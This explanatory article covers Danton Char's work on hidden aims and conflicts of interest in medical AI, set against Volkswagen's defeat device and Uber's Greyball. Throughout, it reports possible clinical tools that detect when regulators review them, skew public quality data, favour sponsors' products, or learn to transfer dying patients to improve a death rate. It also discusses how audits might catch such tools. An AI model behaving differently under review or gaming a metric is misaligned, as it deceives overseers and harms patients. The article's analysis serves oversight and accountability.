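# Danton Char on conflicts of interest and hidden aims in the design of medical AI

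## The warning and its comparisons with Volkswagen and Uber

Danton Char is a pediatric cardiac anesthesiologist and bioethicist at Stanford University. Stanford University's profile page, *Danton Char*, lists his appointments in the anesthesia department and the Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics. Stanford Medicine's *Danton Char* describes his research on the ethical problems of bringing new technologies, such as genomic testing and machine learning, to the bedside. In March 2018, Char published a short article in the New England Journal of Medicine with two Stanford colleagues, Nigam Shah, a specialist in medical informatics, and David Magnus, the director of the ethics center. Among other things, they warned that people could design medical software to serve aims unknown to doctors and patients. They compared this risk with two corporate scandals, Volkswagen's use of software to cheat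 on emissions tests and Uber's use of a tool called Greyball to evade city inspectors.

### Software, money and duty at the bedside

A clinical algorithm is software that uses patient data to predict, diagnose or recommend care. People write some by hand, as a list of rules or a points score. Others are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past patients' records. Clinical decision support is software that shows clinicians alerts or recommendations during patient care, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a suggestion to order a scan. Clinicians can ignore these messages but often cannot see why they appeared.

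Hospitals and suppliers can both gain financially from what medical software suggests. American hospitals report quality metrics, such as death rates. Public ratings draw on these metrics and payers use them to set reimbursement, so a hospital that improves its figures can gain even if its patients do not. Whoever supplies drugs, tests, devices or referrals earns more when software recommends more of them.

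A physician has a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests ahead of the physician's own. Software companies and hospital managers, by contrast, seldom meet the patient and may have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or organisational interest that pulls their decisions away from the patient's good. Building a clinical algorithm takes engineers and large stores of data, and institutions usually decide whether to buy one, so the clinician who uses the tool has often had little part in building or choosing it.

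### The argument of the 2018 article

Char, Shah and Magnus (2018), in *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*, began with a more familiar problem, the bias that a model picks up from its training data even if nobody intends it. When researchers used data from the Framingham Heart Study to predict cardiovascular risk in nonwhite populations, they overestimated the risk in some cases and underestimated it in others. The paper also described a loop that could arise in intensive care. If clinicians always withdraw care from extremely premature infants, a model trained on the records may predict that extreme prematurity is always fatal.

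They then turned to design intent, which is what the people who build, buy or deploy a tool want it to achieve. Greyball was their example of an algorithm that a company designed to act unethically, and Volkswagen's software was their example of a more complex deception. Private companies that design machine learning for clinics, they argued, could face similar temptations. They named four possibilities:

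- Designers might teach a system to guide clinicians toward actions that raise quality metrics without reflecting better care.
- A system might skew the data that go to the public evaluation of a hospital.
- A system might identify when hospital regulators are reviewing it.
- Decision support might earn money for those who design or buy it. It could favour a drug, test or device in which one of them has a financial interest, or change where clinicians send their patients, and the clinicians would not know.

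Each of these is a hidden aim, a goal that someone builds into a tool or pursues through it without telling the clinicians and patients concerned. That makes them a different kind of problem from biased data. A team that trained its model on too few nonwhite patients has made a mistake that it presumably wants to fix, and collecting better data would help. But if a team wants its tool to steer referrals to its own clinics, the tool is already working as intended, and better data would only make it more effective at steering them.

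A Stanford news release, *Researchers say use of artificial intelligence in medicine raises ethical questions* (Hannon, 2018), blurred this distinction by presenting designer intent as one source of bias among others. In it, Magnus said that bias can enter health data through human bias, through design, and through the ways health systems use the data. The article's own order is more useful here because the remedies differ.

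Char and his coauthors argued that the structure of American health care makes these four possibilities plausible. They described a "perpetual tension between the goals of improving health and generating profit", and noted that the people who build and buy machine-learning systems are unlikely to be the ones at the bedside. The designers' intent may therefore differ from the goals of the care team and patients, which may create ethical strain. This gap also unsettles the fiduciary relationship. If a recommendation comes from a system that a company built and a hospital bought, it becomes unclear who owes the patient loyalty, even while a physician is still providing the care. They discussed remedies only briefly, asking physicians to learn how such systems work and suggesting some mix of policy, programming and task-force work.

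Char and colleagues wrote only of temptations and of what systems might do. They reported no clinical algorithm with a hidden aim, and they did not mention the health-record software designed to cheat on certification tests. They argued that hospitals were a reason for worry because the incentives were similar. Companies elsewhere had built software to get around a costly measurement, and medicine has costly measurements too.

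Char gave a more concrete example in an interview later in 2018, which Vesely reported in *Ethical questions journalists should consider when reporting on AI in health care*. Char pointed to algorithms that predict at admission whether a patient will die within 30 days. A hospital could use the prediction to find very sick patients early and target their care better. But patients in the last month of life are also very expensive, and the same prediction could inform recommendations meant to reduce spending on them. Char advised journalists to ask whether, and how, such tools help patients.

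The example widens the warning, because the prediction may be accurate and the code may contain nothing improper, while the hidden aim lies in how the hospital uses the prediction. Magnus raised a related case in Hannon's release: "What if the algorithm is designed around the goal of saving money?" He also asked what would happen if treatment decisions came to depend on a patient's insurance or ability to pay. Saving money can help patients, since a hospital that wastes less can treat more people. But Char told a reporter in Physics World's *Is artificial intelligence ethical in healthcare?* that profit and the best outcomes for patients "may at times conflict". When they do, it is a problem if the clinician does not know which of them the tool favours.

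### How Volkswagen's software worked, and how road tests exposed it

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are pollutants that help form smog, and researchers have linked them to asthma attacks. US law limits how much NOx a car may emit, and manufacturers have to certify that their cars comply. In the standard test, the car runs through a published sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars.

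In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began to design a diesel engine for stricter American emission limits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised that they could not meet the NOx standard with an engine that would attract enough buyers, and they decided to cheat with software. The software compared the car's behaviour with the published test sequence. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notice that lists the software's inputs, including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and barometric pressure. If these matched a test, the car ran its emission controls in full. Otherwise the software cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

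The legal name for this is a defeat device, which EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* defines as any device that "bypasses, defeats, or renders inoperative" a required part of the emission controls. Volkswagen's device detected emissions tests and made the car pollute less during them than in ordinary use. The medical comparison relies on this difference between performance in tests and in ordinary use.

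Around 2012 some cars developed hardware faults, and the engineers suspected that driving in test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also activated a feature that recognised the angle of the steering wheel. The company issued the change to existing cars as a software update, which it presented to regulators and customers as an improvement to durability and emissions.

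Laboratory tests could not reveal any of this, because the cars were clean in the laboratory. It was discovered by comparing those results with emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) describes the equipment as the size of a couple of shoe boxes. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) drove three cars over five routes in California that covered highway, city and mountain driving, and drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

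Two of the cars were Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat, and the third was a BMW. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the standard allowed, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times as much. The BMW stayed at or below the standard except on hilly rural roads, where it exceeded it about tenfold. Both Volkswagens passed in the California regulator's laboratory. The one that made the long trip averaged 0.26 grams of NOx per kilometre on the highway, about sixteen times the 0.016 grams it averaged in the laboratory. Malfunctions or cold engines were unlikely to explain the difference, because the engineers had scanned all three cars and found no malfunctions, and they had driven with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones.

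Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating. The council had not been looking for cheating either. Its director, Drew Kodjak, told Scientific American that it had seen high emissions from cars in Europe and suspected that European tests were weaker than American ones. Turning the discrepancy into a finding required the regulators' authority. For more than 18 months, the Justice Department says, Volkswagen employees answered increasingly specific questions with data that pointed to innocent technical faults. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts that the company admitted to the devices only in September 2015, after the EPA and the board had demanded an explanation. Volkswagen had been selling such cars since the 2009 model year, about 590,000 of them in the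 United States. It pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. One of the settlements also required it to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed the discrepancy.

### How Greyball worked

Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested, while Uber's Greyball tool identified users it suspected were officials. Uber began carrying passengers in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without a permit, and city officials tried to hail its cars to enforce the rules. According to Reuters' *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017), Uber could ignore or cancel requests from places near enforcement agencies, or from accounts whose credit cards it believed belonged to government workers, and could tell those users that no cars were available.

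The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers in two weeks. One city employee hailed four cars within half an hour at a concert hall, and all four drivers cancelled. The employee swore an affidavit about it at the time, but the city learned the reason only in March 2017, when the New York Times revealed the Greyball tool.

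The bureau then looked for signs that evasion had continued after Uber received its permit in April 2015, using a method that resembles the road test. Officers had inspected some cars by hailing them through the app, so a company could have recognised the officer and sent one of its best drivers. They had inspected others by walking up to them in the airport waiting lot, without using the app. A large gap between the two sets of results would have suggested evasion. The bureau found no marked difference, but cautioned that it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative". Of 17 other agencies that answered its survey, seven had suspected Greyball or something like it, and four said they had evidence. Portland imposed no fine. Uber acknowledged the tool and said it would stop using it against regulators. Reuters' *Uber Is Under Investigation By the Justice Department* (2017) reported, citing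 two sources, that federal prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation.

### How far the comparisons hold

Greyball matches the possibility that a clinical system might identify its reviewers, because it picked out inspectors and gave them a different service. Volkswagen's device matches that possibility too, and also the skewing of data for public evaluation, because the certification results did not reflect how the cars ran on the road. The other two possibilities match much less closely. A tool that recommends a drug because the tool's maker owns a stake in it has no need to detect a test. The advice itself does the harm, so the tool can give the same advice to inspectors and doctors. The same is true of a tool that nudges clinicians toward whatever improves a hospital's score.

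Investigators could compare what Volkswagen and Uber did with existing rules. Volkswagen was subject to a numerical emissions limit, a statute that banned defeat devices and an agency that could refuse to certify its cars. Portland required Uber to have a permit, although it did not explicitly ban blocking officials until its rules of April 2015. Medicine also has regulators, but it often lacks an agreed numerical standard. Char and colleagues acknowledged in the same article that the correct diagnosis and the best practice in a given case can be controversial. If a decision-support tool recommends more scans than a sceptical physician would order, its maker can defend them as thorough care, and may well be right.

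Detecting that a tool behaves differently under review does not require agreement on what good care is. It only requires measuring the same thing with and without the inspector present, as the engineers did with NOx and Portland did with its two kinds of inspection. But a difference does not establish intent. Volkswagen could offer innocent explanations for a year and a half, and the BMW exceeded the limit tenfold on hills but was not part of the case against Volkswagen.

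The comparisons also assume that someone deliberately wrote the hidden aim into the software. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test detector, argued about it at a meeting and obtained a manager's authorisation, according to the Justice Department, so there was code to find and someone to charge. A machine-learning model can acquire an aim with less deliberation, from its training target, which is the quantity its designers train it to predict or improve. If a hospital trained a system to recommend whatever lowers its recorded death rate, the system could learn to recommend transferring dying patients elsewhere, since that would lower the rate just as keeping them alive would. No one need have written such a rule or wanted it. People would still have chosen the target and decided whether to keep the system once they saw what it did, but an investigator would not find a line of code telling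 it to transfer dying patients.

West Virginia's engineers found the problem without reading code, and their method would work just as well on a learned model that behaved better when watched. But it would miss a model that had learned to transfer dying patients, because that model would do so whether or not it was being watched.

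## Char's proposals for examining what a tool is designed to do

If a hospital tool sends dying patients elsewhere because someone trained it to lower a death rate, an investigator can learn this only by asking what its makers and buyers wanted from it. In the brief remedies they offered in 2018, Char, Shah and Magnus warned against building machine-learning systems as black boxes, whose workings users cannot inspect, and thought that health care could hold machine learning to the ethical standards it already applies to people. They did not say who would check a tool or what that person would look at. Char has worked on this since, first on paper and then by interviewing the people around particular tools.

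### The 2020 framework

In *Identifying Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning Healthcare Applications*, Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner (2020) divided a tool's life into conception, development, calibration and implementation, with evaluation and oversight running alongside. For each stage they listed questions to ask and the ethical issues that the answers might raise. The parts relevant to hidden aims are the conception stage and the monitoring after a hospital starts using the tool. Many of the other issues, such as privacy and the ownership of patients' data, have little to do with hidden aims.

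Char and colleagues wanted the people who design and deploy a tool to declare, when it is first conceived, their intentions and goals and the situations in which clinicians should use it. Clinicians, patients and regulators could then judge whether they support the goal and whether the tool is likely to reach it. Neither judgement requires much mathematics. A nurse who learned that a hospital had bought a discharge tool to free beds could object to that goal without knowing how the tool calculates its score.

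They paired the declaration with what they called auditability, which would let others check whether a tool was likely to match it. An auditor would have access to the algorithm's design, training data, training process and validation methods. For the first clinical use, they borrowed a practice from clinical trials, in which a team records its study design, outcome measures and analysis in advance so that an auditor can later compare the plan with what the team did. Auditability is probably the framework's most useful protection against hidden aims. If a hospital declared that a tool would improve the care of dying patients, but engineers had trained it to lower the recorded death rate, an auditor could find the mismatch in the training records even if the tool behaved the same whether or not anyone was watching.

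Char and colleagues went further and wrote that medical systems must have an explainable architecture, one that follows the way physicians reason and rests on clinical evidence. This is hard to achieve, since some neural networks are opaque even to their designers, and it may not be necessary for finding hidden aims. Even when a tool is a simple points score that anyone can read, a reader may not know why its designers chose those points. Char and colleagues also accepted that transparency must be balanced against the protection of intellectual property, but they did not say where the balance lies. A company with something to conceal would presumably claim trade secrecy.

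The conception stage ends with the disclosure of conflicts of interest. These include individuals' financial interests, such as payments and shares, and any operational interest of an organisation that may conflict with its duty to each patient. Organisational interests matter more for the 2018 warning. A hospital's wish to improve its death rate is not a personal financial interest, so a form covering each person's shares and fees would miss it.

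Abràmoff disclosed in the article that he was founder and chief executive of Digital Diagnostics, an AI diagnostics company, and that he held patents and ownership related to the article's subject. His interest is a reason to read some passages with care, though it does not make the framework wrong. The authors opened with the US Food and Drug Administration's authorisation of an autonomous diagnostic system and cited Abràmoff's trial. Later they argued that people show an "anti-machine bias" when they judge a machine's error more severely than an equally harmful human error. They may be right, but the argument is also convenient for a company that sells autonomous diagnosis. Readers can take that into account only because Abràmoff disclosed his interest, which is how the authors thought disclosure should work for clinical tools.

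One of the framework's questions at conception is what the overall goal is. In *What Counts as “Clinical Data” in Machine Learning Healthcare Applications?*, Skorburg (2020) called such questions overly broad. Skorburg's main concern was data from outside the clinic, such as social media posts, smartwatch readings and phone typing patterns, which often lack the legal protections of medical records. One example was a report from Australia that social media advertisers could tell when teenagers felt insecure and target them at that moment.

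The complaint also applies to hidden aims, although Skorburg did not make that argument. A hospital could truthfully say its mortality model is meant to improve end-of-life care, while also expecting the model to save money. A reviewer would learn more from narrower questions, such as what quantity the team trained the model to predict and who earns more if clinicians follow its advice.

Some of those narrower questions belong to calibration, the stage at which designers choose a tool's cut-off points. Char and colleagues pointed out that every cut-off trades one kind of error for another and that the choice reflects the designers' values. They were thinking of harm to patients, but financial interests can also influence the choice. Lowering the threshold on a screening tool would catch more disease but also send more healthy people for follow-up tests. A company that sold those tests would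 profit from the lower threshold and could defend it as caution.

### Repurposing, and who should watch for it

A declaration made at conception can also go out of date. Char and colleagues warned that a hospital might co-opt a mortality model to limit its death statistics or its costs, and they thought people could predict some such uses before installing the tool. In their more innocent example, a system checks only for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, but patients or clinicians might assume it performs a general eye examination. In both cases the software has not changed, so someone has to monitor how people use it.

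Char and his coauthors said that their framework does not address who should be responsible for what. A well-meaning team can fill that gap when the problem is bias or privacy. The gap is more serious when the problem is a hidden aim, because the managers who repurpose a tool know the most about it and have the least reason to report it. The University of Basel's *Embedded ethics could help implement the pipeline model framework for machine learning* announced a friendly commentary, some of whose authors were at the university. The commentary proposed putting the framework into practice through embedded ethics, in which ethicists work alongside the developers. An ethicist working with a team might well hear what it wants from its tool, but one paid by the developer would also have a conflict of interest.

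Swirsky, Gu and Boyd (2020) were harsher in *An Ethical Framework to Nowhere*. They rejected the claim that the field had no conceptual map, pointing to value sensitive design, a method of considering human values throughout a technology's design that researchers had been developing for over 20 years. They also objected that the framework ties ethical concerns to a linear sequence of steps, so innovation would probably outpace it. They recommended "agile ethics", in which a team revisits ethical questions in rapid feedback loops as the technology develops.

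They have a point about novelty, though an old method would work just as well if it exposed hidden aims. The criticism that the approach is linear is only partly fair. Char and colleagues told users to look back at earlier decisions and ahead to later ones, and wanted inspections for as long as a tool stayed in use. But they described no step at which a discovery during use would require the team to revise its declared goal, and repurposing a tool changes its goal.

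Char, Abramoff and Feudtner published a reply, *A Framework to Evaluate Ethical Considerations with ML-HCA Applications*, with the subtitle "Valuable, Even Necessary, but Never Comprehensive". They thereby conceded that such a framework has gaps, as they had in the original article. They defended the effort by arguing that a failure to anticipate ethical problems had set back other promising technologies, such as stem-cell therapies. They added that ethical concerns had made up a significant part of the Food and Drug Administration's scrutiny of the first autonomous diagnostic system based on machine learning. These are good reasons to ask questions early, but they do not help a reviewer who suspects that the answers are incomplete.

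### Interviews about a mortality model

Char's next step was to put the same questions to several groups of people and compare their answers. Char explained why in *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations Arising from Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the US National Institutes of Health. Building a tool involves a series of decisions, and how people would want to settle each one reflects their values. Ethical problems are most likely where the groups that a tool affects disagree about a decision. Char calls such a disagreement a values collision. The method can help reveal hidden aims without anyone having to admit to them. If the designers and the clinicians describe a tool's purpose differently, the reviewer knows where to look, as the engineers in West Virginia did once road and laboratory tests gave different figures.

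Cagliero, Deuitch and colleagues (2023), with Char as senior author, tried this out in *A framework to identify ethical concerns with ML-guided care workflows*. Their case was a model that predicts which patients are likely to die, so that clinicians can offer them advance care planning, a conversation about the care they would want if they became too ill to decide. The researchers interviewed 17 people, including designers of the model, clinicians who used it, administrators and patients. They drew their categories from the transcripts instead of fixing them beforehand. They found five values collisions:

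- how the end-of-life workflow should run, and how clinicians should introduce the model's output
- who should receive the predictions
- how to trade off benefits and harms
- whether the design team has a fiduciary relationship to patients and clinicians
- whether and how to protect early research on the tool from outside pressure, such as news coverage, before the research is complete

Of these, the disagreement about fiduciary duty matters most for the 2018 warning by Char, Shah and Magnus that machine learning makes it unclear who owes the patient loyalty. The people who built and used a working model disagreed about whether its designers owed patients this loyalty.

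The design team drew three priorities from the findings, none of which settled that question. The team would look at other ways to fit the model into care. It would make clear that it had evaluated the prediction only for identifying a need for advance care planning, not for other purposes related to mortality. It would also shield the research from scrutiny until it had finished studies with defined endpoints.

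The clarification deals directly with repurposing, but it only warns against it. Honest users can learn from it where the evidence stops, but a manager who wants the list of dying patients for another reason can still read the list. The shielding is harder to reconcile with the 2020 framework. There are decent reasons for it, because early publicity can exaggerate a tool's value or end its development before anyone knows whether it works. But it would also keep outsiders away when a hospital could most easily abandon a tool with a bad purpose.

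In Char's slides on this case, an interviewee describes a much more troubling request. People had asked whether the interviewee's team could predict which patients had 24 hours or less to live. The plan was to place those patients in observation, or "Obs", where a patient is in the hospital's care without being formally admitted. The interviewee, who was disgusted, explained that "if they die in Obs, they don't count as a death".

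This is the closest thing in Char's published work to a real case of the 2018 warning about skewed data for public evaluation. It is one person's recollection. Char identified neither the speaker nor the institution, and nothing in the slides indicates that anyone carried out the request. Still, it is evidence that someone in health care asked for such a tool. An audit of the software would have missed the hidden aim, which lay in the admission policy. A reviewer could detect it in operation by comparing how many patients died under observation before and after the hospital adopted the tool. No hospital would have declared this aim in writing. It came to light because someone who knew about it and objected told an interviewer.

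Interviews can also show that a tool has no clear purpose. The grant behind this work was for AI that deals with pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lung. According to Char, Stanford Health Care had no dedicated response team for the condition, so no clinical service "owned" its management or had performance targets for it. The interviews suggested that AI had no clear use or immediate value there. No aim is hidden in such a case, but if a hospital installs a tool without an agreed purpose, whoever finds a use for it later can decide what it is for.

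### HEAL-AI and the hospital's own review

Char now does this work routinely at Stanford Health Care, which requires a Fair, Useful, and Reliable Model (FURM) assessment of every proposed use of AI. Char and Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and of health policy, lead the Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for Artificial Intelligence (HEAL-AI). HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes the lab's ethical assessment as one component of the FURM assessment, which also covers usefulness, fairness and financial implications, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI*.

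The lab aims to finish each assessment within 30 days. It begins with an intake interview about how the tool works and where it would fit into care. It then interviews eight to ten of the tool's proposers, users and patients. It also holds focus groups with a standing Patient Partner Panel, whose members receive training in the basics of AI. The lab asks them, for example, when a hospital should seek patients' consent and how a predictive tool should balance missed cases against false alarms. The panel and a group of AI ethics experts review the draft report. The final version goes to the proposers and to the hospital's Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether the tool goes ahead.

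HEAL-AI describes its approach as coaching, and gives proposers feedback to help them make the strongest possible case for their plan. This works well for a team that has overlooked something, but less well for a team with a hidden aim, which would learn from the feedback how to present its plan better. The lab's list of interview topics includes cost, transparency and fairness but not conflicts of interest, although the lab does look for places where the expectations of developers, clinicians and patients differ.

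Its recommendations often concern safety monitoring and whether to tell patients about a tool, according to Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care*. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, by Mello, Char and Xu, cites a survey in which 63% of respondents said it was very true that they would want to know if AI was used in their care. But a hospital can tell patients that it uses AI without saying what it hopes to gain.

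There is little public evidence of what the lab has changed. HEAL-AI says that it sometimes helps the hospital turn a tool down, but gives no number or example. In 2026 the news site STAT reported on the patient panel, and Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* quotes STAT's description of patients "reshaping tech decisions" on matters ranging from alert fatigue to missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws. Mello, Char and two patients wrote in an editorial that a year's experience had shown that patients' insights were useful and did not slow the assessments. These are the lab's own impressions. In the slides, Char listed whether anyone acts on such recommendations as an open question, and proposed outcome studies to find out.

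At least one assessment dealt with money. One of the three sample reports in HEAL-AI's *Resources* covers a tool that predicts whether the hospital can successfully challenge an insurer's refusal to pay, and drafts the appeal letter. The other two cover software that helps radiologists write reports and software that writes notes of clinic visits. None covers a tool built around a quality metric. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a February 2026 policy brief that Char wrote with Mello, Trotsyuk and others, drew partly on the lab's evaluations of such insurance tools. It describes the main aim of AI tools for providers in this area as securing authorisation and payment.

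That aim is hardly hidden from the staff, and it often coincides with the patient's interest. Appeals are worth making. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* cites an 82% overturn rate in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal insurance programme for older Americans. But the hospital's interest can conflict with the patient's. A hospital that knows the odds of each appeal could pursue the likely winners and drop the rest, leaving some patients with bills they had a small chance of avoiding. Those patients would have no way of knowing that a prediction had played a part.

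The lab is also developing a simulation tool called FairFlow, with a $1 million award from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (Stanford Health Policy, *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process*). FairFlow estimates how a model would affect different groups of patients once a hospital acts on the model's output, including patients who cannot easily come back for the extra care it recommends. Char and Mello intend FairFlow to detect bias, but it might also detect a tool that steered poorly insured patients away from care, because it would show those patients benefiting less, whatever the cause.

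Stanford Health Care, where these reviews take place, gains if a tool saves money or improves its ratings, and its own committee makes the final decision. The group of people involved is also small. Shah, the hospital's chief data scientist, co-wrote the 2018 warning, the paper that Char's slides cite for the mortality model, and the 2023 study of that model's ethics. That does not suggest bad faith, and someone who knows a model well can help reviewers understand it. But if the request to hide deaths in observation had come from a hospital's leaders, an internal reviewer would have had to report it to those same leaders. The patient panel, the outside funding and the publication of sample reports make it somewhat harder to hide such a finding, but none of them gives the lab the power to stop a tool.

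In a 2022 commentary, *Challenges of Local Ethics Review in a Global Healthcare AI Market*, Char described another limit of this approach. Hospitals review tools one at a time for their own use, while companies sell the same tool in many places. A company that Stanford turned away could offer its product unchanged to a hospital without such a review.

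## Other views on how to guard against hidden aims

HEAL-AI's interviews work only if people are willing to talk and the hospital wants to ask. Other approaches depend less on that willingness. Researchers can measure what a tool does without examining its makers' intentions. Governments can force developers to publish certain facts, or prosecute them for selling recommendations. Courts and contracts can make developers pay for the harm their tools cause, which Char has also supported.

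### Testing what a tool does

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to those with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, tested a widely used algorithm of this kind by comparing its risk scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one academic hospital with the patients' medical records. Among patients with the same score, the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

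The bias arose because the algorithm was trained to predict the cost of each patient's care, which hospitals used as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients had poorer access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' illness, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost with measures of health, the bias fell by 84%.

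Nobody needed to wish Black patients harm. An insurer, or a hospital that bears the cost of its patients' care, has an ordinary interest in knowing who will be expensive, because extra help may prevent some of the expense. Cost is also easy to predict, since every insurance claim records it. But once cost became the target, patients were chosen for help according to the payer's interest, and a doctor who saw only a "risk score" could easily take it for a measure of illness. More data would not have solved this, because even a perfect forecast of cost would have ranked a sick patient who got little care below a healthier one who got a lot.

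The study is the best argument for testing tools instead of asking designers about their aims. If asked, the designers could have sincerely said that they wanted to help the sickest patients. Char's 2020 framework starts with a declaration of goals, which would have recorded that answer. Testing revealed the harm without requiring anyone to admit it or even know about it.

Still, someone had to decide what to test the score against. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed an audit against cost. Obermeyer and colleagues checked it against illness because the programme was supposed to help people who were ill. Even an incomplete declared goal therefore helps an auditor, because it shows what the tool should be good at. They also had access to the scores, the patients' records and the target, which most outsiders lack. The auditability that Char,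 Abràmoff and Feudtner asked for would give more people that access.

### An invented example of an audit

In an invented example, a hospital uses a decision-support tool that recommends a certain drug, and an auditor reviews the records of 10,000 live visits. The clinical guideline supports the drug in 600 of them, but the tool recommended it in 900, including 320 outside the guideline. When the auditor runs the same records through the vendor's test environment, the copy of the software that the vendor offers for inspection, the tool recommends the drug in 610 visits.

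The first gap is between the tool's live advice and the guideline. The tool recommended the drug for 900 patients and the guideline supports it for 600, but only 580 patients are in both groups. The tool therefore missed 20 patients for whom the guideline supports the drug, and 320 of its recommendations, more than a third, fall outside the guideline. This is a good reason to look further, but it does not show that anyone wanted to sell more of the drug. The guideline may be out of date, or the designers may have set a low threshold because they thought undertreatment was the greater danger. Some of the 320 patients may have had a good reason to take the drug that the auditor's reading of the guideline did not allow for.

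The second gap, between 900 recommendations in live use and 610 in the test environment, exists whether or not the guideline is right. The patient records are the same in both, so the difference must come from the software, its settings or the data that reach it. A vendor that wanted to pass inspection could have built a defeat device, as Volkswagen did. But the test environment might also be running last year's version, the hospital might have lowered the threshold after installation, or the live system might receive laboratory results that the test copy does not.

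The auditor can narrow down the cause by installing the live version in the test environment with the live settings and data feeds. If the count rises to about 900, the cause was a difference in the version, settings or data feeds, and the next step is to find out who made the change and why. If it stays near 610, the software may be responding to the test environment itself, which would be much more alarming. To learn who arranged that and what they stood to gain, someone would still have to read the contracts and messages or interview the people involved, as Char does.

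An audit like this could also miss a hidden aim completely. If the drug had five equivalent brands and the tool always named the one whose maker paid for it, the auditor could still find that all 600 recommendations followed the guideline in both environments.

### Requiring disclosure

For a time, federal rules required developers to disclose who had funded a tool. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, the decision-support requirements in ONC's HTI-1 rule meant that developers had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied as part of their certified software. People in the field call this kind of label a model card.

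HTI-1, a regulation reprinted in the government's guide *Decision support interventions* (2024), required developers to name the "funding source of the technical implementation" for a tool's development. They also had to state the tool's intended use, its intended patients and users, and its intended role in a decision, such as informing clinicians or replacing their judgement. The regulation further required them to list known risks and inappropriate uses, and to describe the value the tool produced as output. Developers could mark some items as unavailable, including the results of outside validation, but not the funding source or the intended use.

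Such a label could have helped in several of the cases described so far. If it had listed "predicted cost" as the output of a risk score, a hospital would have had reason to ask whether cost was a good guide to illness. Staff could learn from a list of inappropriate uses that a mortality model should be used only for planning care. Every hospital that bought the product would get the same label, whereas HEAL-AI reviews tools for only one hospital.

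The funding item, however, covered only who paid to build the tool, while the 2018 warning was also about who earns money when clinicians follow the tool's advice. A company could truthfully state that it funded its own software and still have a stake in the drug that the software recommends. A stated intended use can also be true but incomplete. The rule gave access to "a limited set of identified users" and did not require anyone to show the label to patients. It let hospitals add their own attributes, so a hospital could have added a line about who profits, but it would have had to find the answer itself.

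In December 2025, the government proposed to abolish the model cards through a rule known as HTI-5, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). According to a fact sheet from ASTP/ONC, as the office was then called, the proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven. The law firm Reed Smith reported that the office justified dropping the model cards by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argued more broadly that lighter requirements would help new developers enter the market and so give hospitals more choice.

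The office dropped much of its proposal but kept this part. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reported that the final rule removed only 14 criteria but ended the model card requirement completely, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule was published on October 28, 2026, and most of it takes effect on December 28. The requirements were therefore still in force in early December 2026.

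Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the office's final reasons and the objections to them. The office found that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also held that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of commenters on the cards wanted to keep them. Some replied that the main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety, not clinicians at the bedside.

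The commenters had the better argument about hidden aims. A doctor on a night shift will not investigate who funded an alert, but a purchasing committee might, and it can refuse to buy the tool. Leaving the matter to other regulators also leaves a gap, because many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and a tool can favour a sponsor's drug without discriminating against anyone. But the office was right to ask for evidence that the cards did some good, and neither the objections nor the short time the requirement was in force supplied much. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts. A large hospital system can probably insist on that, but a small one may have to take what the vendor offers.

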